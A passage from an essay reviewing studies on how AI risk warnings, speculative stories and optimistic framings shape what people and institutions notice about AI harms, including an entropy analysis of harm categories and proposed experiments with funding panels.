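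If extinction warnings seldom move the public to act, they are unlikely to crowd out other risks through public pressure. They would have to do so by influencing the smaller number of people who write laws and award grants.

### Stories about health care

Stories can sometimes widen the range of harms people think of. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 45 people fill in a form describing an imagined health care product, its benefits and the harm it might do. One group did this unaided, another first read short stories by a language model in which such a product helped or hurt someone, and a third also discussed the stories with AI-simulated experts.

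The researchers sorted the harms into 17 kinds. Among people who had read no stories, 79% of answers fell into three kinds: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. Only the group that discussed the stories mentioned cultural harms, political harms and violence aided by technology.

To compare the groups, Zhao and colleagues used *entropy*, which measures how evenly answers are spread. If p is the share of answers that name a given kind of harm, then:

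entropy = −(sum over all kinds of p × log₂ p)

If everyone names the same harm, entropy is 0 bits. If the answers divide equally among four kinds of harm, each share is ¼ and log₂ ¼ is −2, so entropy is 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits. An equal split over all 17 kinds gives the maximum, log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally common kinds.

| Group | Entropy of harms | Equivalent number of equally common kinds |
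|---|---|---|
| No stories | 2.33 bits | 5.0 |
| Stories | 2.93 bits | 7.6 |
| Stories and discussion | 3.70 bits | 13.0 |

Entropy for benefits rose too, from 2.41 bits to 3.24 and 3.87. The stories therefore did not simply make people gloomier.

The study is small, and most participants had technical backgrounds, so doctors or patients might respond differently. Two people classified the answers and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.44 for harms on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Entropy also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, since a group that names many trivial harms scores higher than one that concentrates on the two most dangerous. Participants may also have repeated harms from the stories they had just read. Even so, it is a useful warning that participants who read no stories mostly thought of the same few harms when asked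 what could go wrong with a medical product.

### Hopeful accounts

The claim about promissory visions requires a different test, in which people read an attractive account of an AI-enabled institution and researchers see which dangers they overlook. The closest is a British experiment by Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. About 1,200 people each read three short descriptions of public services, covering tax, welfare benefits and decisions about bail. Each description presented the service in one of five ways, chosen at random:

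- Officials do the work, as they do now.
- AI does routine work and brings benefits.
- AI brings the same benefits, but the state loses its own expertise and comes to depend on the system.
- AI brings the same benefits, but people may be unable to challenge its decisions.
- AI brings the same benefits, but nobody can easily see how it reaches decisions.

Reading only about AI's benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also made people feel slightly less in control of government decisions. Adding one paragraph about a danger reduced their sense of control much more. The average score for loss of control was 4.14 when officials did the work, about 4.5 when people read only about AI's benefits, and between 5.36 and 5.43 when they also read any of the three warnings. With a warning, trust fell below its level for human officials, and about two thirds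 of readers wanted the state to use less AI.

The warnings closely resemble failures in hospitals and welfare offices, such as lost skills and weak appeal routes. People cared a lot about these dangers once someone mentioned them, but reading only the optimistic version left them more trusting. This is reasonable evidence that leaving a danger out of a vision affects how readers judge the plan. It doesn't show that the vision hid the danger, because Wuttke and colleagues did not ask readers to name risks, and people who have read nothing might overlook the same ones. Each person also read three descriptions in a row, so a warning about tax could have influenced the answers about bail.

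Optimistic messages can also affect support for regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, told 2,142 American adults about either good or bad effects of AI on the environment. The good news lowered support for regulating AI and the bad news raised it. Hoes and Gilardi also had one group read about benefits, but the text of their article gives no effect sizes for it.

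None of these researchers gave people a hopeful account of an AI-run hospital or benefits office and then asked them to list, unprompted, what could go wrong. A study that did so could use Wuttke and colleagues' descriptions and sort the listed harms by Zhao and colleagues' method. One group would read an official vision, another a neutral description, and a third nothing. If the first group listed fewer failures that occur even when the software works than the others did, that would be direct evidence that the vision had narrowed what people notice. If all three groups listed the same few, something other than the vision would be causing the neglect.

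### From readers to committees

Even that experiment would test individuals, whereas the claim about agendas is about organisations with limited time and money. Suppose a parliamentary committee has room for ten hearings on AI and plans to give five to public services. Its members read a warning about extinction and add four hearings on that. In a survey, every member might say they now worry more about both subjects. But unless the committee finds more time, it will have to drop four other hearings, which may well be ones on public services.

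The committee might also find more time. Fear of a subject can lead a government to create a new agency or budget, some of which may go to other risks. Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers is mildly encouraging, since the share on safety rose more than tenfold while the share on ethics held steady. Expertise is harder to expand. A regulator with three people who understand AI cannot quickly hire thirty, and their superiors decide what those three work on.

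Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*. They accept that Hoes and Gilardi's results count against distraction in individuals, but consider the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention an open question. Public opinion may also be a poor guide to these institutional effects. In a 2025 survey of five countries, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. They argue that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy.

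Researchers have seldom run such experiments on people with any influence over the AI field. One exception is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), in which 111 AI experts rated nine statements before and after reading one of four texts, chosen at random. The sample was small, with fewer than 30 people per text, and only a tenth of those invited took part. The statements were about advanced AI and the dangers of losing control of it, so the answers could not show whether concern about present harms had changed.

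A better experiment would give decision-makers a fixed budget to divide. A research funder could send its review panels different background papers, some with a vision of AI-enabled hospitals and some without, and record how each panel divided the same sum among proposals. Ministers are unlikely to agree to randomised briefings, but a funder that already runs several panels could do this cheaply.
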